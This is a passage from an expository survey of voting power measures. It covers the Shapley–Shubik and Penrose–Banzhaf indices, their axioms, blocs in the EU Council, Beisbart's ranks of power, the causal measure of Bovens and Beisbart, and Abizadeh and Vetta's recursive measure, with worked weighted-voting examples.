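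Under [3; 2, 1, 1], voter 2 is critical when voter 1 says yes and voter 3 says no. This has probability p(1 − p), which averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Voter 1 is critical unless both others say no, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)² and averages 2/3. If each voter instead has her own probability, drawn independently of the others', the average chance that voter 1 says yes and voter 3 says no is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is voter 2's Penrose–Banzhaf figure.

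A random order produces the same numbers because we can create the order by giving each voter a random arrival time between 0 and 1. If a voter arrives at time p, each of the others has arrived before her with probability p, independently of the rest, so her arrival time serves as the shared probability.

If each member of the Security Council votes yes with probability p = 0.9, a permanent member is critical about 66 per cent of the time and a non-permanent member about once in 28,000 votes. If p is one half, the figures are 5 per cent and 0.5 per cent. Averaging over all values of p includes many proposals with wide support, which would almost never occur if voters decided by tossing coins.

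If voters share the same unknown probability of voting yes, every total number of yes-votes from 0 to n is equally likely. The fifteen-member Council would then be unanimously in favour one time in 16, compared with one time in 32,768 if each member decided by tossing a coin. This alternative way of expressing ignorance, which treats totals as equally likely rather than each division into yes and no voters, therefore leads to the Shapley–Shubik index.

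Machover, in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, denies that the shared probability represents ignorance. He accepts that it makes the index a measure of influence, since it involves neither bargaining nor a prize, but he thinks this influence is a posteriori because the model assumes that voters behave like clones. He is right that the model adds a tendency to agree that is not part of the voting rule, though "clones" is too strong, since two such voters still disagree a third of the time.

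The best argument for this tendency is that voters often judge proposals by a common standard. A panel of engineers voting on whether a design is safe will mostly say yes to a good design and no to a bad one, so p measures how good the design is. If we do not know which designs the panel will see, it is natural to leave p open. We would need voting records to tell whether real voters behave more like such a panel or more like independent coins.

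Penrose's identity fails under a shared probability, because the votes are no longer independent. Under [3; 2, 1, 1], voter 2 gets the result she votes for with probability 3/4. The identity would therefore give her a power of 1/2, but she is critical with probability only 1/6.

### What the axioms settle

Shapley and Shubik claimed that any scheme for assigning power other than their index would lead to logical inconsistency. In a footnote they based this on *symmetry*, which gives equal power to members in equal positions, and *additivity*, which requires power in a system made of independent parts to agree with power in the parts. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the claim is false. Shapley's 1953 proof requires adding games together, and a coalition that wins under two voting rules is worth 2 in their sum. No voting rule has a coalition worth 2, so the proof does not apply if we consider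 only voting rules.

Pradeep Dubey repaired the argument in 1975 by replacing additivity with a condition called *transfer*. The *join* of two rules for the same voters passes a proposal if at least one of the rules would pass it, and their *meet* passes it only if both would. Transfer requires that, for any two rules, a voter's powers under them add up to the same total as her powers under their join and meet. Dubey's other conditions are that a voter's power doesn't depend on her label (*anonymity*), that a dummy has no power, and that everyone's power sums to one (*efficiency*). Only the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies all four conditions.

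The rule [3; 2, 1, 1] shows how to calculate power from the conditions. It is the join of two rules, one requiring yes-votes from voters 1 and 2 and the other from voters 1 and 3. The meet of these two rules requires unanimity. In the first rule, voter 3 is a dummy and has no power, and voters 1 and 2 have 1/2 each because their positions are alike. Similarly, in the second rule, voters 1 and 3 have 1/2 each and voter 2 has no power. Under unanimity, everyone has 1/3. Transfer then gives voter 1 a power of 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 and voter 2 a power of 1/2 + 0 − 1/3 = 1/6. The same method works for every voting rule, because each is a join of unanimity rules like these, one for each winning coalition that needs all its members to win.

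In *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, Dubey and Shapley kept anonymity, transfer and the dummy condition but replaced efficiency with the requirement that the voters' powers add up to the total number of swings divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. Voters 1 and 2 still have 1/2 each when they alone decide, but under unanimity each of the three voters now has 1/4 instead of 1/3. Transfer then gives voters 1 and 2 powers of 3/4 and 1/4, their Penrose–Banzhaf values. These two lists of axioms for the indices differ only in the sum that the powers must have.

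Both sums are hard to defend without first deciding what power is. Efficiency makes sense if voters are dividing something of fixed size, but someone who thinks of power as influence will deny that the total is fixed. Requiring the total to equal the number of swings comes close to assuming that we should count swings and weight them equally, and Napel calls this condition "admittedly artificial".

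Felsenthal and Machover also find Dubey's transfer condition "by no means compelling" for a measure of voting power. Equivalently, the condition says that when a rule change lets additional sets win, the change in each voter's power depends only on which sets these are. This must hold if power is the chance of being critical, because each new winning set creates or removes particular swings. It is less plausible for bargaining, where the value of a new possible ally may depend on how many a voter already has.

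Later theorists looked for clearer conditions. In *Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices revisited* (2001), the economists Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano kept only anonymity from the earlier lists and restated the other axioms in terms of collective decisions. A single axiom still separates the two indices. *The axiom of equivalence to individual power and the Banzhaf index* replaces the condition on the total with the requirement that any two voters' combined power equal the power of some single voter under some rule. This requirement also singles out the Banzhaf measure, but it is hard to see why anyone would insist on it in advance.

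The Penrose–Banzhaf measure does not need axioms to justify it, because it has a direct meaning as a probability. Felsenthal and Machover think that only axioms could justify the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of a priori power.

### Influence and prizes

In 1995, Felsenthal and Machover still called the Shapley–Shubik index the only reasonable index of a priori power. Three years later, in a paper with William Zwicker, they introduced the terms I-power and P-power and argued that the indices measure different things. By then they had also found that the Shapley–Shubik index violates a postulate they considered important.

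I-power and P-power rest on different assumptions about what voters want. Under I-power, each voter decides on the merits of a bill. Under P-power, voters want to be among the winners because the winners have something to divide, such as ministries in a new government. They bargain before they vote and hold one another to their promises. The voting rule doesn't determine the size of the prize, so P-power can only be a voter's share of it.

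When a committee changes from unanimity to simple majority, each member's Shapley–Shubik index stays the same, although her influence grows. Machover adds that a member who expects to disagree with the others may still prefer unanimity, an attitude he calls the "Thatcher-in-Europe syndrome".

Shapley wrote in 1962 that in voting "the acquisition of power is the payoff", and one of his two examples was the Security Council. Felsenthal and Machover object, much as Coleman did, that a Council resolution is not a private good for those who voted for it. This is a strong objection to applying P-power to most legislation, but not to applying it where politicians divide offices or money.

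Even there, the random order is a doubtful account of how voters would divide the prize. Taken literally, it gives the whole prize to the pivotal voter and nothing to those who joined before her, so they would have had no reason to join. Shapley and Shubik themselves called the scheme "just a convenient conceptual device". In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2000) go further. They call the random order and similar stories "mere representations" of the index and argue that such stories cannot justify it because they are not convincing models of how coalitions form.

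More explicit theories of bargaining often give different shares. John Deegan and Edward Packel assumed in 1978 that the only coalitions to form are those that need every member to win, that all of these are equally likely, and that the members divide the prize equally. Under [3; 2, 1, 1], these assumptions give the three voters 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. They can also give a smaller voter more than a larger one. Under [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], the voter with weight 20 gets 0.15 and each voter with weight 15 gets 0.18.

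Napel thinks that a more compelling measure for such cases is the *nucleolus*, the division that makes the greatest dissatisfaction of any coalition as small as possible, then the next greatest, and so on. A coalition's dissatisfaction is its worth minus what its members receive. Under [3; 2, 1, 1] the nucleolus gives everything to voter 1. If voter 2 received anything, voters 1 and 3 could do better by leaving her out, and voters 1 and 2 could do the same to voter 3. The nucleolus also matches the expected payoffs in models where a randomly chosen member proposes a division that gives the others the smallest total share needed to form a winning coalition, and Napel cites evidence from the European Union in its favour. The nucleolus violates transfer, one of Dubey's axioms, so anyone who accepts it as the right account of bargaining has to reject that axiom.

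Some bargaining models yield the Shapley–Shubik index, but in those Napel describes, every member must accept the agreement whatever the voting rule, and the rule affects only who gets to propose. Machover concludes that no compelling model exists for more than two voters. He and Felsenthal still consider the index the most reasonable candidate for measuring P-power, but they doubt that P-power can be made coherent.

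### The pivotal voter without a prize

A better defence of the index does not depend on dividing payoffs. In *I-Power and P-Power*, Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz treat the order as a ranking of the voters by how strongly they support a proposal. If the pivotal voter votes yes, everyone ahead of her also votes yes, because they support the proposal more strongly, and it passes. If she votes no, everyone behind her also votes no, and it fails. The result therefore always matches her vote. On this view, both indices are probabilities of being in a decisive position, and it does not matter that Shapley and Shubik derived theirs from a theory about dividing payoffs.

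This interpretation is close to what Shapley and Shubik had in mind. *The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities* (1988), by Straffin, quotes their remark that the order might stand for degrees of support, with the most enthusiastic members first. Napel explains that the pivotal voter would then be the least enthusiastic of those whose support the proposal needs, so its sponsors must win her over, perhaps by changing its details.

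Napel makes the idea more precise for decisions along a scale, such as the size of a budget. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. Under simple majority, the only option that no other can defeat is the ideal point of the weighted median voter. She is the voter whose weight brings the running total to a majority, counting from either end of the scale. If the ideal points are drawn independently from the same distribution, every order of voters along the scale is equally likely, and a voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the probability that the decision is exactly her ideal point.

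This interpretation also changes how power should be divided in a fair assembly of delegates. Suppose each delegate adopts the position of the median citizen in their constituency, and citizens of the same constituency tend to have similar views. A citizen's chance of being the median in a constituency of n people is 1/n. To give all citizens equal influence, a delegate's index should therefore be proportional to n, rather than to its square root as in Penrose's rule.

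Turnovec and colleagues are therefore right that the index can measure influence, but this kind of influence differs from being critical. When all three vote yes under [3; 2, 1, 1], voter 2 counts as decisive in the order 1, 2, 3 only if we assume that, had she voted no, the less enthusiastic voter 3 would have done the same. The index suits decisions in which the voters line up along a common scale and can amend the proposal. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure is easier to justify when they must accept or reject a fixed proposal and judge it on grounds unrelated to each other's.

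### When the Mediterranean members form a bloc

Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis argued in 1999 against using power indices for the European Union. One of their examples was a possible Mediterranean bloc of Italy, Spain, Greece and Portugal in the fifteen-member Council. They gave the sum of the four countries' normalised Banzhaf indices as 0.332 (the separate figures add up to 0.322). If the four always voted together, the bloc's index would be only 0.247. Garrett and Tsebelis asked why governments would ever form a bloc if doing so reduced their power.

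If the index were an expected share of a fixed prize, four governments that could expect 32 per cent separately would be foolish to accept 25 per cent together. Merging can also reduce voters' combined share under the Shapley–Shubik index. Three members who must decide unanimously have 1/3 each, but if two of them merge, the two remaining voters have 1/2 each, so the pair's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If these are shares of a prize, the pair would not merge voluntarily.

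In terms of influence, the four countries would not lose by forming a bloc. Felsenthal and Machover calculate that their separate Penrose–Banzhaf powers, before normalising, sum to 0.325, while the bloc's power would be 0.355. The bloc's normalised index is lower because the other members would gain even more. Turnovec and colleagues note that the sum of everyone's power is the average number of critical voters in a division. Dividing the absolute figures by the normalised ones shows that this average would rise from about 1.0 to about 1.4, and the other eleven members' combined power from roughly 0.7 to 1.1. One member's chance of being critical can rise without lowering anyone else's, because several voters can be critical in the same division, whereas a larger share of a fixed prize always leaves less for the others.

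The rise from 0.325 to 0.355, however, does not prove that the four should form a bloc, since the sum of their separate powers does not measure their influence as a group. Each government would also have to vote with the bloc even when it disagreed. Felsenthal and Machover showed in 2002 that forming a bloc can benefit its members even when the bloc's power is less than the sum of their separate powers, and can harm them even when it is greater.

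## Power as the chance to change the result together with others

People often vote alike without having agreed to form a bloc, because they share opinions or follow the same leader. One could still measure their a posteriori power as the chance of being critical, calculated from how often each division really occurs. Machover's *Discussion topic* gives an example, due to G. Wilmers, in which this seems to go wrong. Five people decide by simple majority. They never split three to two, which rules out 20 of the 32 divisions, and the other 12 are equally likely. A voter is critical only when the other four split evenly, which makes the full vote three to two. So nobody is ever critical, and everyone's power is zero by this measure.

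Machover thinks it would be "absurd" to call these voters powerless, though he does not say what their influence consists of. He sees that the chance of success is no substitute for power, because a dummy who happens to share a dictator's opinions succeeds as often as the dictator. He suspects that the usual concept of power is "too individualistic" for voters who do not act independently.

Kaniovski defends the zero with a more extreme example. Three voters decide by simple majority and always agree, half the time on yes and half the time on no. Kaniovski writes that they "may have power, but they have no voting power", because they never leave one another a chance to cast a decisive vote. Persuasion and authority are other kinds of power, which can affect voting power only indirectly.

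The zero correctly reflects that, under majority rule, any one of the three could change her vote without changing the result. If the rule required unanimity, any one of them could stop a proposal that the other two supported, and her chance of being critical would be one half. But the zero does not measure how close a voter is to being able to change the result. Abizadeh and Vetta respond in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) by giving partial credit to votes that helped without being critical. Beisbart instead extends the idea of being critical from single voters to groups.

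### From critical groups to ranks of power

In Beisbart's definition, a group is critical in a division if, with everyone else's vote unchanged, the proposal would pass if all the group's members voted yes and fail if they all voted no. In symbols, if S is the set of yes-voters, a group G is critical when S ∪ G is winning and S \ G is not. Suppose only voter 1 of the five votes yes. Voters 2 and 3 are then a critical group, because their votes would bring the total to three. Voters 2, 3 and 4 are also a critical group, although any two of them would be enough.

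A group's power is the probability that it is critical. If all divisions are equally likely, the power of any two voters as a group is the sum of their separate powers. In a committee of five, this is 3/8 + 3/8 = 3/4. In Wilmers's example, the separate powers are zero, but voters 2 and 3 are critical as a group half the time.

Beisbart then defines an individual voter's *rank* in a division as the size of the smallest critical group that contains her, so a voter with rank 1 is critical in the ordinary sense. When only voter 1 votes yes, each of the others has rank 2, because she needs one partner to pass the proposal. Voter 1 has rank 3, because she already votes yes and needs two others to join her. In *Measuring Influence under Probability Models with Dependent Votes*, Beisbart (2007) puts this as a practical question, asking how many people a voter would have to convince to get her way.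 Only one group of the right size has to be able to change the result.

A voter's *power of rank* k is the probability that she has rank k. In a committee of five her rank depends only on the other four votes:

| How the other four vote | Her rank | Probability if all divisions are equally likely | Probability in Wilmers's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two yes, two no | 1 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Three to one, either way | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
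| All the same | 3 | 1/8 | 1/3 |

The same reasoning works for any number of voters n under simple majority. If a proposal needs m yes-votes, a voter is critical when exactly m − 1 of the others vote yes, and her rank rises by one for each vote by which they miss that number. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b people from a, and counting it as zero when b is negative or larger than a, her power of rank k is

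[C(n − 1, m − k) + C(n − 1, m + k − 2)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹

for k greater than 1, if all divisions are equally likely. The two terms count the divisions in which the others fall short of m − 1 and those in which they exceed it.

The voters in Wilmers's example thus have no power of rank 1 but some power of ranks 2 and 3. Kaniovski's three voters always have rank 2, because each would need exactly one of the others to join her in changing the result.

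The ranks are most informative when voters differ in how far they stand from the centre. Beisbart imagines five voters, ordered from least to most liberal, who decide on liberal proposals by simple majority. Whenever one of them votes yes, everyone more liberal does too, so only six divisions can occur. If these are equally likely, the middle voter is critical a third of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. Measured this way, the two moderates next to her have no more power than the two extremists. But a moderate can change the result alone or with one partner two thirds of the time, compared with half the time for an extremist, which fits the ordinary idea that an extremist is further from deciding anything.

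Beisbart also uses ranks to distinguish rules that give voters the same Penrose–Banzhaf power. In one committee of four, any three members can pass a proposal. In another, voters 1 and 2 can pass a proposal together, as can voters 3 and 4. Every member of both committees has a power of 3/8. In the first committee, a member needs two partners to change the result when all the others vote no, whereas in the second she never needs more than one. Her powers of ranks 1, 2 and 3 are 3/8, 1/2 and 1/8 in the first committee and 3/8, 5/8 and 0 in the second. This is a weaker argument for ranks, because Coleman's power of a collectivity to act already distinguishes the two rules. The first committee passes a proposal in 5 of its 16 divisions and the second in 7.

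### Dummies and free riders

A voter's powers of all ranks add up to one, because she has exactly one rank in every division. This is true even of a dummy, since a critical group stays critical when she joins it, although she contributes nothing. If all divisions are equally likely, the dummy's power of rank 2 under [3; 2, 1, 1, 0] is 7/8, because some other voter is critical in seven eighths of the divisions and the dummy forms a critical pair with that voter.

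Every voter has non-zero power of at least one rank, which Beisbart counts as a merit. The non-zero figures in Wilmers's example therefore cannot show that those voters have any influence. A dummy, whose vote never affects the result, always has rank 2 when voting alongside a dictator, since the two together can always change the result. Kaniovski's three voters also always have rank 2, so their ranks do not distinguish them from such a dummy.

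Ranks do better at comparing voters under the same rule. Beisbart says one voter has more power overall than another if she is at least as likely to have rank 1, to have rank 1 or 2, and so on, and more likely in at least one of these cases. In [3; 2, 1, 1, 0] this definition correctly puts voter 1 first, voters 2 and 3 next, and the dummy last.

Some pairs of voters, however, cannot be compared in this way. Under [5; 3, 2, 1, 1, 1], suppose that only two divisions occur, with equal probability. In the first, voters 1, 3 and 4 vote yes. Their total weight is exactly 5, so voter 3 is critical and has rank 1. Voter 2 has rank 2. In the second, nobody votes yes. Voter 2 could pass the proposal with voter 1's help and so has rank 2, while voter 3 would need two partners and so has rank 3. Voter 3 is therefore more likely to have rank 1, but voter 2 is more likely to have rank 1 or 2.

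Beisbart replies that a good definition of an everyday concept need not rank every pair, and hopes that realistic probabilities will seldom produce pairs it cannot rank. This is a reasonable reply if the aim is to describe power, but it is less satisfactory for someone choosing a council's voting weights, who would have to decide how much a chance of acting alone is worth compared with a chance of acting with one partner.

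Aleandri and Dall'Aglio (2025), in *With a little help from my friends*, think the problem comes from counting voters whom the group does not need. One of their examples shows how this can distort a comparison between rules. At first, voter 4 can pass a proposal alone, and voters 1, 2 and 3 can pass one together. Voter 1 is critical in one eighth of the divisions and has rank 2 in all the others, because she can always pair up with voter 4. The rule then changes so that a proposal needs voters 1 and 2 and at least one of voters 3 and 4. Voter 1 now has a veto and is critical in three eighths of the divisions. But when all the others vote no, she needs two partners instead of one, so her chance of having rank 1 or 2 falls from 1 to 7/8. Beisbart's comparison therefore does not count the change as a gain for her, even though she has lost only the option of pairing up with a voter who could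 have passed the proposal without her.

Aleandri and Dall'Aglio consider only groups in which every member is *essential*, meaning that the group would no longer be critical without her. A voter's rank is then the size of the smallest such group that contains her, and a dummy has no rank at all. Their main illustration has eight voters. The smallest sets that can pass a proposal are {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6, 7}, and voter 8 is a dummy. When only voter 1 votes yes, the two definitions give the other voters these ranks:

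| Voters | Beisbart's rank | Rank when every member must be essential |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 and 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 and 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | none |

Beisbart's definition gives voters 6, 7 and 8 rank 3 because they can join voters 2 and 3, who could change the result without them. Aleandri and Dall'Aglio call them free riders. They also prove that in any division, every voter outside the smallest critical groups has a Beisbart rank exactly one higher than the voters inside them. So once we know how many people it would take to change the result, we learn from a voter's rank only whether she could be one of them.

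Beisbart had considered a similar requirement in an appendix and rejected it, because whether a voter is essential can depend on her own vote. Suppose again that only voter 1 of five votes yes. Voter 2, who voted no, could pass the proposal together with voter 3, so both are essential. If voter 2 had already voted yes, voter 3 could pass the proposal alone and no group would need voter 2. The other four votes are the same in both cases, so the requirement measures more than the opportunity the others leave her.

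Aleandri and Dall'Aglio answer that this standard suits a voter's solitary effort but not joint action. They propose changing the partners' votes first and then checking whether the voter would be critical. For instance, if voter 3 switched to yes, voter 2 would be critical. But she would be critical whichever way she had voted, so the test does not match their ranks, which depend on her vote. The test might be more useful for defining a measure than for defending their ranks. The smallest number of partners who would have to switch before a voter became critical would be a measure that excludes dummies and still depends only on the other votes.

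The essential ranks partly measure success, because a voter can be essential only if she is on the side that got its way. Under simple majority, every voter on that side is essential to some group, so her total chance of having a rank equals her chance of success. This chance is 11/16 in a committee of five if all divisions are equally likely, and 5/6 in Wilmers's example.

When Aleandri and Dall'Aglio applied their ranks to the Italian parliaments elected in 2013 and 2022, the totals were very similar for all parties, from the largest to those with a single seat. In the 2018 parliament, by contrast, ten of the fourteen parties were dummies. The Five Star Movement could form a majority in both chambers with any one of the three next largest parties, and those three together could also form one without it.

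### Commanding other people's votes

A voter can change her own vote without anyone's permission, but a voter of rank 2 can change the result only if someone else also votes as she wishes. Beisbart describes this as letting her pick other votes and "command" them together with her own. He compares her to someone who cannot afford a house alone but could buy one with her many friends, and who therefore has some say in what happens to it.

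One objection is that the chosen partners may never act together. Suppose voters 1 and 2 of five have voted yes, and voters 2 and 3 always vote against each other. The group of 2 and 3 is critical because the proposal would pass if both voted yes, but they never do. Beisbart answers that they still could, and that the objection confuses having power with using it, a mistake Morriss called the exercise fallacy.

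Another objection is that the number of partners a voter needs is a poor measure of how hard it is to find them. One colleague may be impossible to persuade, while ten others may follow as soon as somebody goes first. Beisbart replies that the Penrose–Banzhaf measure leaves out similar facts. Under unanimity, for example, it counts the last voter as critical even if she is under overwhelming pressure to say yes.

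These replies are convincing about what the group can do, but less so about how much of the group's power belongs to one member. A voter who resists pressure still decides how to cast her own vote, but voter 2 does not decide how voter 3 votes. The house is a fair comparison for a voter whose contribution the group needs, but a dummy is like a friend with no money, who does not help to buy anything. Even a friend with money has no power over the other buyers' savings.

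### Following the causes

Bovens and Beisbart (2008), in *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters*, avoid giving a voter command over votes that she cannot affect. They ask how the result would change if she voted differently and the other voters reacted as they really would. Suppose that she votes no. From what this reveals about the other votes, we can work out the chance that the proposal passes. We then switch her vote to yes, let the change affect only the people whom her vote influences, and work out the chance again. The rise is her influence when she votes no. Her influence when she votes yes is the corresponding fall after a switch to no. The measure, D, is the average of the two:

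D = P(she votes no) × (rise after a switch to yes) + P(she votes yes) × (fall after a switch to no)

Medical researchers use the same formula to estimate the average effect of a treatment. They compare what happened to patients who took the treatment with what would have happened to them without it, and do the reverse for patients who did not take it.

Bovens and Beisbart illustrate the measure with invented voting behaviour for three United States Supreme Court justices. The justices decide by simple majority, and each votes yes half the time. Thomas watches Scalia and votes the same way nine times in ten, while Ginsburg votes independently of both.

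Suppose Scalia votes no. The proposal then passes only if Thomas votes against him and Ginsburg also votes yes, which has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If Scalia had voted yes, Thomas would probably have followed, and the proposal would have failed only if both of the others voted no. That also has probability 0.05, so the chance of passing would have been 0.95, an increase of 0.9.

Now suppose that Thomas votes no. Scalia has then probably voted no too, so the chance of passing is again 0.05. But switching Thomas's vote does not change Scalia's. The proposal would still fail if Scalia and Ginsburg had both voted no, which has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the chance of passing would be 0.55. The rise is only 0.5. If Ginsburg votes no, the proposal passes when the other two both vote yes, which has probability 0.45, and her switch would raise this to 0.55. The figures for switches from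 yes to no are the same, so these rises are also the values of D:

| Justice | Chance of being critical | D if Thomas follows Scalia | D if the two only share opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalia | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Thomas | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ginsburg | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last column assumes that Scalia and Thomas agree just as often, but only because they have similar political views. Neither would react if the other voted differently, so D is the chance of being critical. If everyone also votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no, D equals the Penrose–Banzhaf measure.

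D can be negative. If Thomas and Ginsburg always voted against Scalia, a yes from him would guarantee that the proposal failed, and his D would be −1. Thomas and Ginsburg would each have a D of 1, because either could change the result by voting with Scalia.

The voting record looks the same whether Thomas follows Scalia or merely thinks like him, so nobody can calculate D from it alone. Bovens and Beisbart suggest checking who votes first, or changing one justice's vote experimentally to see whether the other follows. Without such evidence, the record may at best set limits on each voter's D. Influence may also vary by subject. The other justices might follow Scalia on economic questions but oppose him on moral ones, in which case each subject needs a separate calculation.

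Wilmers's example shows how much depends on this information. Bovens and Beisbart suppose that the five people vote in turn and that each vote influences all the later ones. The values of D are then 2/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 0, from the first voter to the last. The record cannot show how the last voter would react to a combination of votes that never occurs, so they had to give the missing divisions a small probability and let it shrink to zero. Depending on how this is done, the fourth voter's value could lie anywhere between 0 and 1/3.

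If the five merely share opinions, however, everyone's D is zero, and so is everyone's chance of being critical. The causal measure therefore supports Machover's view that the five have influence only if some of them affect how others vote. Kaniovski could accept this and still say that such influence is not voting power.

The measure solves Machover's problem of the dummy who agrees with a dictator. If they agree because their opinions are similar or because the dummy copies the dictator, the dictator's D is 1 and the dummy's is 0. But if the dictator always copies the dummy, the dummy's D is 1 as well. Bovens and Beisbart consider this plausible, since the dummy's choice then settles the result.

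They acknowledge the objection that a measure of voting power should count only what a person can do by voting. They reply that casting a vote can itself influence other people, and that a voter's influence through the rule is hard to separate from her influence on others. They add that even in a secret ballot, an opinion leader can make her intentions known beforehand, and one could measure the effect of those intentions instead. This extends the measure well beyond voting, since an adviser with no vote, whose declared wishes the dictator always followed, would have as much influence as the dummy.

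## Crediting votes that helped but were not needed

Bovens and Beisbart look for influence in how one person's vote affects another's, while Abizadeh looks at how votes affect the result. When all three voters reject a proposal under [3; 2, 1, 1], a measure that counts only critical votes credits nobody with the defeat. In The Journal of Politics, Abizadeh attributes this to a "conceptual mistake" in the existing measures, the assumption that a voter exercises power over a result only if she could have changed it by voting differently.

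The defeat had more causes than it needed, which philosophers call *overdetermination*. Abizadeh argues that each of the three voters used some power in defeating the proposal, just as each of the two assassins had a part in the killing. On this view, a voter can use power without being critical.

The comparison with the assassins fits some votes better than others. Either assassin's shot was enough to kill, just as voter 1's no was enough to defeat the proposal. But in a 3–0 vote under simple majority, no single vote is enough. Those voters are more like three people pushing a car that any two could move. It would be odd to say that none of the three helped move the car, but it is less clear how much each one helped.

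One reply is that only the group caused the result. The victim would have lived if both assassins had not fired, and the proposal would have passed if voters 1 and 2 had both voted yes. This reply applies the simple test of what would have happened otherwise to groups, as Beisbart does, without dividing the credit among their members. But a group of voters acts only through its members' votes. If neither shot had any part in the death, it is hard to see how the two together could have caused it.

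A more serious objection is that a vote can help cause a result without giving the voter power over it. In a 3–0 vote, no single voter could have prevented the result. Abizadeh in effect answers that an assassin who fires uses a power to kill, even if the victim would have died anyway. Both ways of speaking are reasonable, and they suit different purposes. Someone deciding whose vote to buy wants to know which votes could change the result, while someone assigning responsibility for a decision also wants to know who helped cause it.

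### How to score a vote

Abizadeh and Vetta turn the argument into a measure by giving each voter a score, her *efficacy*, in every division. A critical voter scores 1 and a voter on the losing side scores 0. A voter on the winning side who is not critical has *partial efficacy*. To find it, look at every division that has the same result but one fewer supporter of it, and take the average of her scores there. ("Supporters" here means the no-voters if the proposal failed.) Those scores may themselves be averages of the same kind, so the definition is recursive. In symbols, if L(D) is the collection of divisions that differ from D in this way,

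aᵢ(D) = the sum of aᵢ(D′) over all D′ in L(D), divided by the number of divisions in L(D).

In a 3–0 vote under simple majority, there are three ways to remove one supporter. In two of them, a given voter stays on the winning side of a 2–1 vote, where she is critical and scores 1. In the third, she is the one removed and scores 0. Her efficacy is therefore (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3.

With five voters, the winners of a 3–2 vote are all critical, so each has an efficacy of 1. If one winner of a 4–1 vote switched sides, the result would be one of four possible 3–2 votes. Each winner stays on the winning side in three of these, so her efficacy is 3/4. Similarly, a 5–0 vote could become any of five 4–1 votes. Each winner stays on the winning side in four of them and has an efficacy of 3/4 in each, which gives 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/5. In general, if all votes count equally and m people support a result that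 needed only q of them, each supporter has an efficacy of q/m.

A voter's power by the *recursive measure* is her expected efficacy, the average of her scores weighted by the probability of each division. A priori, all divisions have the same weight. Under [3; 2, 1, 1] the scores are:

| Votes of 1, 2 and 3 | Result | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | Pass | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
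| Yes, yes, no | Pass | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes, no, yes | Pass | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Yes, no, no | Fail | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No, yes, yes | Fail | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No, yes, no | Fail | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No, no, yes | Fail | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No, no, no | Fail | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 5/6 | 17/48 | 17/48 |

When all three vote yes, voter 1 is critical, and the proposal would still pass if only voter 2 or only voter 3 left. Voter 2 would be critical if voter 3 left, but would score 0 if she herself left, so her efficacy is 1/2. When all three vote no, any one of them could switch to yes without changing the result. If voter 1 switched, voters 2 and 3 would both be critical. If voter 2 or voter 3 switched, voter 1 would be critical and the remaining no-voter would score 0. That gives voter 1 an efficacy of 2/3 and each of the others 1/3.

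A vote earns credit only if it belongs to some set of the votes actually cast that is sufficient for the result and in which every vote is needed. A voter can therefore be on the winning side and still score 0. This happens to voter 3 when voter 2 votes yes and the others vote no. Voter 1's no is enough by itself to defeat the proposal, and voter 3's no could not defeat it without voter 1's.

Voter 1 has about 2.4 times the power of voter 2 by the recursive measure, three times by the Penrose–Banzhaf measure and four times by the Shapley–Shubik index. Unlike the other two, the recursive measure also depends on how the voter herself votes. If voters 1 and 3 vote yes, voter 2 scores 1/2 for voting yes and 0 for voting no, although the others leave her the same opportunity in both cases.

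### The random walk

*A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* also interprets the score using a random walk through the divisions. The walk starts from the division that occurred and removes randomly chosen supporters of the result one at a time, skipping anyone whose removal would change the result, until every remaining supporter is critical. Since a voter who becomes critical stays critical, her efficacy is her chance of being among those who remain. After a 5–0 vote, for example, three of the five remain, so each voter's chance is 3/5. The recursive measure is the chance that a voter is critical at the end of the walk, rather than before it begins, as in the Penrose–Banzhaf measure.

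The causal argument supports giving unneeded votes some credit, but it does not determine how much. When all three voters say no under [3; 2, 1, 1], two sets of votes are each just sufficient to defeat the proposal. One contains only voter 1's vote, and the other contains the votes of 2 and 3. Giving the two sets equal weight would give each voter an efficacy of 1/2. The random walk instead gives voter 1 twice as much credit as each of the others, because two of its three possible first steps lead to the set containing only her vote. Someone could accept Abizadeh's whole argument about the assassins and still prefer the equal weighting.

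The 2024 version of the paper, in *Games and Economic Behavior*, also derives the measure from a set of axioms. The two classical indices have axioms too, so the derivation alone does not favour the recursive measure. The axioms support it only if someone who preferred different fractions would have reason to accept them.

### A million voters

The recursive measure avoids the zero that troubled Machover in Wilmers's example, where five voters never split three to two. Each winner in that example has an efficacy of 3/4 or 3/5, and each voter has a power of 3/5. Kaniovski's three voters, who always agree, have a power of 2/3 each.

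These are exactly the figures the voters would have if all divisions were equally likely, and this is no coincidence. Under simple majority with an odd number of voters n, it takes (n + 1)/2 votes either to pass a proposal or to defeat it. The random walk therefore always ends with (n + 1)/2 critical voters, and the scores in any division add up to that number. The average voter's power is

(n + 1) / 2n,

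however people vote. A habit of voting together can shift power from some voters to others, which matters for lasting minorities, but it cannot change the average. So the measure gives Wilmers's voters some power, but it does not register that they never leave one another a chance to decide anything.

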